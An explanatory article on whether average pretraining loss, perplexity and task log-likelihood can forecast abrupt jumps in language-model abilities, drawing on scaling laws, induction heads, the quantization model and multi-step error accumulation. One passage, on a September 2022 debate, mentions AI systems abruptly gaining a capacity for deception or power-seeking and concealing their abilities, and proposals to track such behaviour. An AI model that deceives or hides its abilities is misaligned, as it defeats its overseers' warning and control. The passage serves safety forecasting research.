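# Why average loss and perplexity may say little about what a language model can do

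## What do loss, perplexity and benchmark scores measure, and what is in dispute?

Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives more probability to what actually comes next in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The loss is the average of a penalty that rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next piece of text. Loss falls as models and datasets grow, and the curve is so regular that engineers can forecast the next model's loss before they train it.

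Most people want a language model to do arithmetic, translate or write programs, rather than predict the next word on a web page. Some also want to know in advance whether a larger model could deceive its users or break into a computer. Researchers measure these abilities with separate tests, and on some of them the score stays flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. Researchers disagree about whether the steady fall in loss as models grow helps predict these scores.

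### Scoring a sentence

Language models process text in tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, and a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units. For a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(t_N | t₁ … t_N₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a token on the basis of the tokens before it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a token that the model expected with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, which equals about 0.69 nats.

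Suppose that a model gives the six tokens of "The train was late again." the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| train | 1/512 | 9 |
| was | 1/4 | 2 |
| late | 1/16 | 4 |
| again | 1/16 | 4 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The penalties add up to 24 bits, so the loss is 4 bits per token, or 2.77 nats. Perplexity is exp(L), where L is the loss in nats, and here it is 16. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000.

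Two tokenizers may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which makes loss per token hard to compare between models that use them. Researchers therefore also use bits per character, the total penalty in bits divided by the number of characters. The example has 25 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so its total penalty of 24 bits comes to 24/25, or 0.96 bits per character.

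More than a third of the loss in the example comes from "train", which nobody could have guessed, and almost none from the full stop. A second model might give "train" a probability of 1/128 and "late" 1/64, with the rest unchanged. Its total loss would still be 24 bits and its perplexity 16, although it predicted "train" better and "late" worse. In practice, researchers compute the loss on a validation corpus, which is text kept out of training, and publish one aggregate figure for millions of tokens. That figure depends on the corpus as well as the model, because computer code, encyclopaedia articles and private letters are not equally hard to predict.

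### What a scaling law gives

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss (or, in some later work, a test score) as a function of model size, data or compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. One well-known example concerns GPT-3, the model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in 2020. The independent writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay of the same year, worked with the formula

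L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days; one such unit is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. For a model with a thousand times as much compute the formula gives 1.24. In terms of perplexity this is a fall from about 5.7 to about 3.5. The small exponent means that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly a tenth, and on a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line.

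That line cannot continue forever, because text is not wholly predictable. Some loss must remain however large the model is, and later formulas include a constant for it. The more important limitation here is that the equation relates compute to average loss over text and has no term for arithmetic, translation or any other ability. To predict an ability from the law, a forecaster also needs to know how the loss relates to the score on a test of that ability.

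### Benchmarks and emergence

A benchmark is a collection of tasks, a task is a set of similar questions, and an item is one question. BIG-bench, which comes up often in this debate, is a benchmark of more than two hundred tasks from many research groups. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right; the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Accuracy needs to be compared with chance, because a model that guesses will get about 25 per cent of four-option questions right but almost none of the questions where it must write out a number or a sentence. Downstream performance means scores on tasks other than predicting the next token of the training text.

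Task loss is cross-entropy averaged over the tokens of a task's correct answers, whereas aggregate loss is averaged over general text. Much of the literature reports task loss with the sign reversed, as the log-likelihood of the answer, so higher is better. The two losses are easy to confuse because both are cross-entropies and both tend to fall smoothly.

Emergence is the pattern in which a task score stays near chance over a range of scales and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the term and collected examples, several of them from BIG-bench. Its appendix compares error rate with cross-entropy loss on a handful of these tasks. On three classification tasks, the loss kept improving with more training compute even while the error rate was close to random, so the loss showed progress that the error rate did not show. On three tasks where the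 model had to generate its answer, the loss curve bent visibly (an "elbow") where the error rate began to fall.

### What a hundredth of a bit is worth

Much of the later dispute grew out of an argument in Gwern's 2020 essay. The essay follows a model through training and gives rough figures, in bits per character, for what it has learned at each stage. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies and word spacing lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. The figure drops below 3 once the model has learned which words tend to occur near one another, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, samples sound human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern puts human performance on the same prediction task at about 0.7, but that number is uncertain, since Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, in which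 people guessed the next letter, gave a range from 0.6 to 1.3.

The early reductions in loss are large but reflect little that anyone would call intelligence. Later reductions are tiny. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which a woman, Janelle, ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no grasp of gendered pronouns would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which would add one bit to its total loss on the sentence. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, so Gwern puts the gain from mastering the pronoun at less than 0.02. For rarer failures, such as a story in which someone is alive and ten sentences later dead, Gwern estimates less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

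Part of this argument supports using loss as a measure. If a model predicted every text as well as a person could, including conversation, mathematics and stories full of scheming characters, it would be hard to deny that it had the abilities that such prediction requires. But this applies only to a model that predicts that well. Before a model reaches that point, a large fall in loss may reflect a better memory for facts, while a tiny one may reflect the beginnings of reasoning. Gwern made this explicit in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022, arguing that a model will memorise a great many facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile, because facts reduce the loss a lot and reasoning helps with the next token only occasionally. The 2020 essay says that neither its author nor, as far as he could tell, anybody else knew what a further fall of about 30 per cent from GPT-3's loss would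 bring.

In late 2021 Gwern objected to a chart of results on the Penn Treebank, an old standard corpus of newspaper text. Another participant in a debate about the pace of AI progress had plotted the results and concluded that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that the chart precisely measured the wrong thing. He argued that a score of 0.80 bits per character on that corpus does not explain why a model should be useful when one scoring 0.90 is largely useless. No one, he said, had predicted the size or the loss at which a model would begin to learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, as GPT-3 did. Nor could anyone extrapolating the trend say at what loss a model would be able to hack computers, solve Winograd schemas (short puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to), or earn enough to pay for the next reduction in loss. He thought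 perplexity could identify only the point at which a model reached human level, and that by then the information would come too late to be useful.

Defenders of the trend lines replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to more concrete measures and sometimes find a simple relation. Google's work on a chatbot, for example, had found a nearly linear relation between perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were. Defenders also compared the trend lines to the long, steady growth in the number of transistors per chip. People could not use that growth to predict when the smartphone would appear, but they could use it to predict that surprises of that order would keep coming. Defenders also suspected that the quantities said to jump were always ones that nobody had measured properly, and some invited the sceptics to name a jump beforehand and bet on it.

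The chip analogy seems right, but it leaves much of Gwern's complaint unanswered. A falling loss may be good evidence that models will become more capable in general without showing when any particular ability will appear, and Gwern's complaint was about timing.

### The exchange of September 2022

In September 2022 two AI safety researchers, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, were more hopeful about predicting sudden jumps in what an AI system can do. They worried that such a jump, known as a "sharp left turn", might outpace the methods for keeping the system safe. If a capacity for deception appeared that abruptly, developers would get no warning and no chance to practise dealing with it. Perez and Nanda pointed to seven BIG-bench tasks on which the usual score turns sharply upward at a certain model size. The BIG-bench paper also plots the log-likelihood of the right answer per character for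 these tasks, and those curves rise smoothly, even at sizes where the usual score shows no progress. Perez and Nanda took this as evidence that researchers can foresee a jump before a model is capable of the behaviour, and they proposed tracking the log-likelihood of deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in the same way. After objections, they narrowed their claim, saying that the trend might show whether such a behaviour would eventually appear, but not when.

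Gwern again asked, as he had the previous year, what perplexity predicts each jump and which point on the smooth line marks it. He also noticed that the seven plots showed smooth log-likelihood curves for tasks where performance jumped, but no log-likelihood curves for tasks where it stayed flat. If log-likelihood improves smoothly on the flat tasks too, nobody could tell from those curves alone which tasks had jumps in performance. This is a fair objection to the plots as evidence, and more data could settle it.

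Gwern's broader objections concern averages. He held that overall perplexity has a very unclear relation to particular kinds of performance. A model might improve on a rare but vital subset of text, and the gain might be undetectable in the noise of a small validation set. Perez and Nanda had used a much closer measure, the likelihood of the answers to each task, but Gwern extended his objection to tasks as well. A single figure for all of BIG-bench would conceal the tasks on which progress is jagged, and he saw no reason to think that the individual tasks are "atomic", meaning that each tests one ability and cannot be split into parts that improve at different scales. If a task about logical puzzles mixes reading, memory and deduction, its smooth curve may conceal a jump in one of them, just as an overall curve can conceal a jump in one task. Gwern called this a measurement regress. A smooth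 task curve could therefore mislead, but whether real benchmark tasks are mixed in this way is an empirical question, and he offered no measurement of it.

Gwern's last objection is about hindsight. Once an ability has appeared, an analyst can look back for a subset of items on which progress would have looked smooth. Gwern argued that finding one is worthless to a forecaster, who would have had to know the right subset beforehand. With enough ways to divide the data, an analyst can find smooth progress in almost any history. The objection does not quite fit the seven tasks themselves, which were plotted because their scores jumped, not because their likelihoods were smooth. It applies more strongly to the hope that a suitable smooth curve will be available for the next ability.

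Gwern cited another reason to distrust curves, an experiment from that autumn with PaLM, a family of Google models. On a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies, PaLM models of every size scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. When the experimenters changed the prompt so that the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, accuracy rose with model size from about 45 per cent to nearly 100. The same models had received no further training, so the flat curve had been a result of the original prompt.

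Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for AI safety research, disagreed. He argued that smooth curves on a task are good evidence that the model itself is changing much more smoothly, and that any abruptness is in its behaviour or in how that behaviour is scored. For example, accuracy on a task that requires several correct steps in a row will rise suddenly when each step becomes reliable enough. On this view, forecasters who extrapolate trends should extrapolate the smooth quantities, and do so before the model performs well. He granted that predicting a date from a smooth curve would require details of the test, such as what counts as success and how long the answers are, and he proposed a blind trial in which forecasters see only the results of small models.

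Gwern did not accept that a smooth loss curve implies smooth changes inside the model. Researchers had already found one abrupt change inside language models, the "induction bump", that barely shows in the overall loss. Christiano agreed about the bump and thought that larger models probably go through many such changes with no visible effect on the average. But he replied that this cannot easily explain the BIG-bench plots, because their smooth and jagged measures come from the same questions. A change too small to show in the loss on all text should still show in the loss on the task it affects. This is his strongest argument, though it is weaker if the task is not atomic. If only a few items in the task need the new ability, averaging over the others can hide the change in the task loss too. Christiano also acknowledged that it was not obvious that a smooth precursor always exists, or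 that researchers would know where to look for it.

Other participants doubted that the method would work for the behaviours that had prompted the discussion. One can compute the probability of a test item's right answer, but it is far from clear which string of text to score to track how well a model conceals its abilities. The right answer's log-likelihood may also rise before the model gives that answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that on three multiple-choice tasks, cross-entropy improved for the wrong answers as well as the right one, because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities.

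*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of threshold that Gwern had said nobody could name. On certain tasks, it finds, performance begins to rise only once pretraining loss falls below a specific value, whether the metric is continuous or discontinuous. It also finds that models of different sizes with the same loss perform alike, provided that the corpus, tokenization and architecture stay fixed. But the paper defines emergent abilities as those that can't be predicted by extrapolating from models with higher loss, so by this definition a threshold becomes known only after some model has crossed it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the existence of emergent abilities as an open question. It counts pretraining loss among the predictors of downstream ability,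 but warns that the relation can fail completely when the test material differs in kind from the training data.

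## How can a smooth average loss hide an abrupt change in one ability?

Suppose that one token in every 10,000 depends on a skill such as adding two numbers, and that a model acquires this skill suddenly. Its loss on those tokens falls from 5.0 to 0.5 nats, which means that the probability of the right token rises from less than 1 per cent to about 61 per cent. Its loss on all other tokens stays the same. The fall in average loss is the fall on the affected tokens multiplied by their share of the text:

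ΔL = 0.0001 × (5.0 − 0.5) = 0.00045 nats

If the average loss starts at 2 nats, perplexity falls from 7.389 to 7.386. Under the scaling law for GPT-3, about half a per cent more compute would give the same reduction.

Measured validation loss is also noisy. If the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of the average over 10 million independent tokens is 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.00095 nats, which is twice the size of the 0.00045-nat effect. Tokens in real documents resemble their neighbours, so the true error is larger. Much of this noise cancels when a researcher scores two models on the same text, because the same tokens tend to be hard for both, and a careful comparison might then detect the effect. But the researcher could not identify its cause from the average alone, because slightly better prediction of ordinary words or a different random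 starting point for training can produce the same change.

The change is easy to detect if the researcher averages the loss over only the tokens that need the skill. The corpus contains about 1,000 of them, and the standard error of their average loss is about 0.095 nats. Their average loss falls by 4.5 nats, almost fifty times the standard error. Averaging over the whole corpus hides this fall, so the researcher has to know which 1,000 tokens to examine to see it.

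### The induction bump

Nearly all language models go through at least one abrupt change of this sort. Most of them are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers throughout training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They found that models of every size with more than one layer form a particular circuit of two heads within a short period.

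In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, called an induction head, finds the token with the matching record and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the heads do more than look up common phrases.

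Olsson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Later tokens are easier to predict if the model can use the earlier ones, an ability known as in-context learning. The difference is less than 0.15 nats before the induction heads form. It rises to about 0.4 nats between roughly the 2.5 billionth and the 5 billionth token of training, then stays there in both small and large models. For a large model, the rise happens only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

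The same event appears on the curve of total loss as the small bump that Gwern had cited, a short stretch where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. Olsson and colleagues found it remarkable that the bump is visible, since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens and the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would be "microscopic" on it. Names and phrases recur in most documents, so induction heads affect a large share of all text, yet they produce only a bump. A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 would not visibly change the curve.

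The bump is even smaller because the new heads make some predictions worse, which offsets some of the improvement in others. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's losses before and after the change on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The family name "Dursleys" occurs several times, and its last token becomes much easier to predict. But the loss on "Potter" goes up when "Mrs Potter" first appears, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before. In the average, this increase offsets part of the gain on "Dursleys". To avoid that problem, the researchers also recorded each model's losses on 10,000 separate tokens and plotted how the whole set moved during training, which produced a path that turns sharply at the bump.

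Experiments on small models show that the heads cause the improvement. When the researchers removed the induction heads from attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form the heads, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, and the researchers could compare the two at only about 15 points in training.

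Christiano replied to Gwern that accuracy and loss seem to improve together during the bump. Both change a great deal on text that requires copying, but show only a blip on text in general. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an experiment that supports this. Small transformers saw examples with two different labels and had to choose the right one for a new item. At first they picked between the two at random. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent, and induction heads formed at the same time. A change of this kind therefore cannot easily account for the BIG-bench plots. The experiment is less encouraging for forecasters, because the task loss itself fell abruptly.

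### Flat loss and moving weights

Task loss can also stay flat while training makes steady progress. Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a random string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k positions matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possibilities. A rule that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one agrees with the answer half the time, which is no better than chance.

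For most networks in the study, error stays at the level of guessing for a long time and then drops rapidly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the apparent explanation, a random search that eventually succeeds by chance. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million trials did. Runs that began with the same initial weights took similar times even when they received different examples. Wider networks brought diminishing returns, although they should have sped up a random search by trying more possibilities in parallel. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew gradually throughout the plateau, and it followed a different course when the researchers trained on noise.

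The explanation is that each training update, averaged over many examples, pushes the weights on the relevant positions differently from the others. The mathematics is simplest for an idealised network that divides the positions into k groups, with one relevant position in each, and multiplies k weighted sums. Each relevant weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If k is 3 and all weights start at 1, a relevant weight w follows

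dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

At t = 0.5 the weight has only doubled, and at t = 0.9 it is 10. The irrelevant weights stay at 1, but there are so many that their combined noise outweighs the relevant weight until late in the run. Barak and colleagues prove that for k of 3 or more, the share of time this network spends with an error of at least 49 per cent approaches 1 as the groups get larger.

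Gwern had mentioned parities as a case so simple and clearly defined that nobody could blame the jump on the scoring. Christiano cited the same research's plot of weight changes as evidence of smooth change underneath. The experiments support both points, but the smooth quantity is a property of the weights, and nobody could have inferred it from the loss. A forecaster would need access to the network's internals and some idea of what to measure. Two wide networks with a polynomial activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) showed no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent real language tasks contain puzzles of this kind.

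### How abrupt steps can add up to a power law

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how a loss curve could be smooth even if models learn many skills abruptly. They suppose that a network learns in indivisible units, which they call quanta. Each one is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that the network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

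Number the skills k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of how often they are useful. The model assumes that the share of tokens that depend on skill k follows a power law,

p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where a is a positive constant and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that every token depends on exactly one skill, and that its loss is u before the network learns the skill and v afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has the average loss

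L(n) = v × (p₁ + … + p_n) + u × (p_n₊₁ + p_n₊₂ + …)

Because all the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = v + (u − v) × (p_n₊₁ + p_n₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill the network still lacks. For large n an integral approximates it well. The integral of x^−(a+1) from n to infinity is n^−a / a, so

L(n) − v ≈ (u − v) / (a × ζ(a+1)) × n^−a

The excess loss, the part that further learning can remove, is therefore proportional to n^−a. If a is 1, a network with the first 10 skills lacks the skill needed for about 5.8 per cent of tokens, and one with the first 100 lacks it for about 0.6 per cent. The network learns each skill in a single step, but the next skill removes only about a/n of the excess loss, so the drops in loss soon become too small to see.

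Relating loss to scale requires another assumption. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and its excess loss is proportional to N^−a. If instead a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require more training data, and the excess loss is proportional to D^(−a/(a+1)), where D is the number of training examples.

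Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 parity puzzles, each with k = 3. Extra bits in the input indicated which puzzle to solve, and puzzle frequency followed a power law with a = 0.4. Average loss fell as a power law with more parameters, data or training steps. Loss on a single puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The experiment shows that abrupt steps can produce a smooth scaling law in data the researchers built to have the required structure, but it doesn't show that text has that structure.

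### One skill or many per token

For evidence about text, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on each of about 10 million test tokens. Pythia is a family of models of different sizes trained on the Pile, a large public collection of documents. Average loss across the six smaller models followed a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve well. If a is 0.083, a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 would be about the 475th that a model learns, and learning it would remove less than 0.02 per cent of the excess loss.

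Token losses do not form two clusters, as they would if the simple model were right and every token depended on one skill and was either solved or unsolved. Losses near zero are the most common, and larger models have more of them, but they contribute little to the average. Most of the average loss comes from much harder tokens, with losses of around 5 to 10 bits.

On some tokens the loss drops at one model size, but more typically it improves at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. A polygenic token has a smoother loss curve because models learn its skills at different scales, and each skill improves the prediction a little. Similarly, a benchmark score should rise sharply if the task needs one skill, or several that models learn at about the same scale, and gradually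 if models learn the skills at different scales.

The theory risks being circular, because it can describe a sharp curve as one skill and a gradual curve as many. To avoid this, Michaud and colleagues tried to identify skills from gradients instead of from the curves. The gradient for a token lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same parameters to predict them, and perhaps the same skill. The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to 10,000 tokens that this model already predicted confidently and correctly.

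Many of the resulting groups make sense to people. One contains number sequences in which the next number is one higher, although the tokens differ. Most groups involve predicting the same token, usually for a consistent reason. The theory also predicts that group sizes should decline from largest to smallest with a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at 0.2 or more. The agreement is weak because this uncertainty allows values of a from about 0.04 to 0.44, which imply very different scaling laws.

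Much of the theory is therefore still assumption. The paper describes the claim that everything a model learns is discrete as the riskiest part, and concedes that a smooth underlying process may be the simpler explanation. Larger models might also learn different things from smaller ones, not just more things. The derivation treats skills as independent, but they may depend on each other. Even the apparently abrupt changes in the loss curves for individual tokens could be noise, since the comparison used only one training run at each model size.

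Other theories explain similar curves differently. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming it, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from an assumption about the barriers that a network must cross during training. Both gradual and abrupt learning can produce a smooth loss curve, so the curve is poor evidence for either.

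If the quantization model is right, it gives a partial answer to Gwern's question about which level of loss corresponds to which jump in ability. A forecaster who knew how often a skill helps predict the training text could place that skill in the order of learning and estimate the scale at which it will appear. But the forecaster would have to count the tokens that depend on a skill no model has yet, and the gradient method finds only skills that a model has already learned.

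### Recall in different architectures

Average loss can also hide differences in the copying skill behind the induction bump when researchers compare finished models. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained models with attention and models that replace it with gated convolutions, which combine tokens using the same filters for every text. Gated convolutions need less compute on long texts, and earlier work had reported that they could match attention in quality. Arora and colleagues found a small but persistent gap in perplexity on the Pile and investigated which tokens it came from.

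They looked for tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same passage. Raw text doesn't label such tokens, so they counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the passage and had occurred no more than 1,250 times in training. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model could have memorised. Recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text. The perplexities below compare attention with Hyena, one of the gated-convolution architectures.

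| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| Attention | 360 | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 358 | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

For the two smaller models, the difference in loss on recall tokens is ln(5.00/2.16), or 0.84 nats. Recall tokens make up 6.4 per cent of all tokens, so they add 0.054 nats to the difference in average loss, which is 0.052 nats in total. Hyena is slightly better on the other tokens. Across the gated-convolution models in the main comparison, recall tokens accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average.

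A model with lower overall perplexity can even be worse at this skill. The larger Hyena model has lower overall perplexity than the smaller attention model (10.07 against 11.01) but much higher perplexity on recall tokens. In another comparison, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better on recall tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

The rule for finding recall tokens is crude, because it misses cases where the earlier wording was similar but not identical, and a model may predict some of the selected tokens without recall. An experiment nevertheless supports the diagnosis. Arora and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding operations that respond to the content of the text to a few layers of a convolutional model. In some cases, they applied these operations only at repeated pairs. *Just read twice* (2024) later applied much the same division of tokens to other architectures,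 so the division is useful beyond the models for which it was first developed.

An older, artificial test of recall had not revealed the problem. Gated convolutions solved that test perfectly because it asked for one item at a fixed position and used a small vocabulary. Ordinary text often requires several recalls at varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A narrow test can therefore also mislead if it leaves out what makes the skill difficult in practice.

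### Loss by website

Researchers can also break the average loss down by the source of the text. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the loss of 90 public language models on pages from 9,841 web domains. They then calculated, for each domain, whether models with lower loss also tended to score higher on a given benchmark. They used rankings rather than raw losses so a few extreme values would not dominate the result.

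The domains that correlate best differ by benchmark. For LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage from a novel, they include personal blogs, a guide to modern novels and a Google Books site. For the German translation of LAMBADA, they include those of a German medical journal and a German Jewish newspaper. Other results are harder to interpret. The ten best domains for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, include those of a children's hospital, an optometry practice and an animal hospital. With thousands of domains and only 90 models, some high correlations will arise by chance, and a correlation does not show that a domain's text and a benchmark require the same skill.

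Thrush and colleagues therefore used the correlations to choose training data. They trained models with 160 million parameters on text selected for each of eight benchmarks, and these models generally did better than models trained on a random selection. They then preregistered further experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a combined score on 22 other benchmarks. The method clearly improved results when it selected from raw web text, and the gains grew with model size. It didn't help when the text had already been heavily filtered. Almost all domains in the filtered text had similar correlations with the benchmark score, so the correlations gave little basis for choosing among them.

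The same study also contains good evidence for using the plain average. Thrush and colleagues tested how well losses predicted the ranking of models left out of the calculation. For ARC Easy, the losses on their selected and weighted domains explained 89.1 per cent of the variation, and the mean loss over all domains explained 86.1 per cent. For SciQ, another set of science questions, the figures were 78.1 and 75.0 per cent. The weighted version did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

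This is consistent with the dilution arithmetic. The 90 models ranged from about 33 million to 9 billion parameters, and across a range that wide, a model that predicts text better is usually better at most things. Predictions were less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as code or other models' output. A model with about 160 million parameters can score above chance on each of the eight benchmarks, so the comparison did not include abilities that appear only in much larger models.

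## Why can a task score jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly?

Task loss, the loss on a task's correct answers, isn't diluted by unrelated text, but it still differs from a benchmark score. Getting from the loss to the score requires combining the probabilities of many tokens and then applying a rule for what counts as success, which often involves a comparison with wrong answers. These steps can turn a steady improvement in task loss into a jump in the score.

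In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak compares a model in training to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to a metre. If the heights of the jumps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2 per cent of the time. That rises to about 16 per cent at an average of 95 centimetres, 84 per cent at 105 and 98 per cent at 110.

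*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. A pass-or-fail benchmark measures the probability that a model's underlying score, Z, is greater than the pass mark, τ. This probability can change sharply even if the distribution of Z shifts smoothly with scale.

### Many steps that must all be right

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets all 20 right with probability p²⁰. Since p = exp(−L), where L is the loss per step, the score is exp(−20L).

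| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (nats) | Average number of wrong steps | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. On a test of a few dozen questions, the model in the top row would probably score zero.

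Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round and asked how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to one half. The answer is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which gives 69 steps for an accuracy of 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

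Both formulas depend on assumptions that rarely hold exactly, such as that all items are equally hard. If the accuracy per step is 0.99 on half the items and 0.81 on the other half, the average is still 0.90, but the score is about 42 per cent instead of 12. The average accuracy per step therefore no longer determines the score, and a mixture of easy and hard items spreads the rise over a wider range of scales.

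Another assumption is that the steps are independent. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

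Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and the more errors they put in, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected. A forecaster who extrapolated from accuracy on the first turn would have greatly overestimated accuracy on later turns.

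Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear when researchers change the metric, but he does not conclude that all emergent abilities are illusory. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require success on several subtasks, and often nobody knows how to divide the task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. So even researchers who could forecast a model's loss precisely might not be able to predict which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the compute can already solve. The table is useful for long addition because the steps can be listed in advance, which is impossible for a proof that no one has found.

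When researchers do know the steps, they can check whether accumulated errors explain a jump. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, wrote a program that generates questions about Korean holidays and zodiac signs, with solutions of five to seven steps. Models scored close to zero below a certain amount of training compute, and scores rose sharply above it. The researchers then used another model to find the step where each answer went wrong. A straight line fitted to the weaker models predicted the accuracy of the five best models at every intermediate step, but not at the last one.

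The last step in the zodiac questions is a simple division, so a new ability is an unlikely explanation. Son and colleagues suggest that errors had accumulated. This is plausible, but accumulating errors should bend the curve a little more at each step, not only at the end. With 50 questions of each type, the test may be too small to show a slight bend.

### The choice of metric

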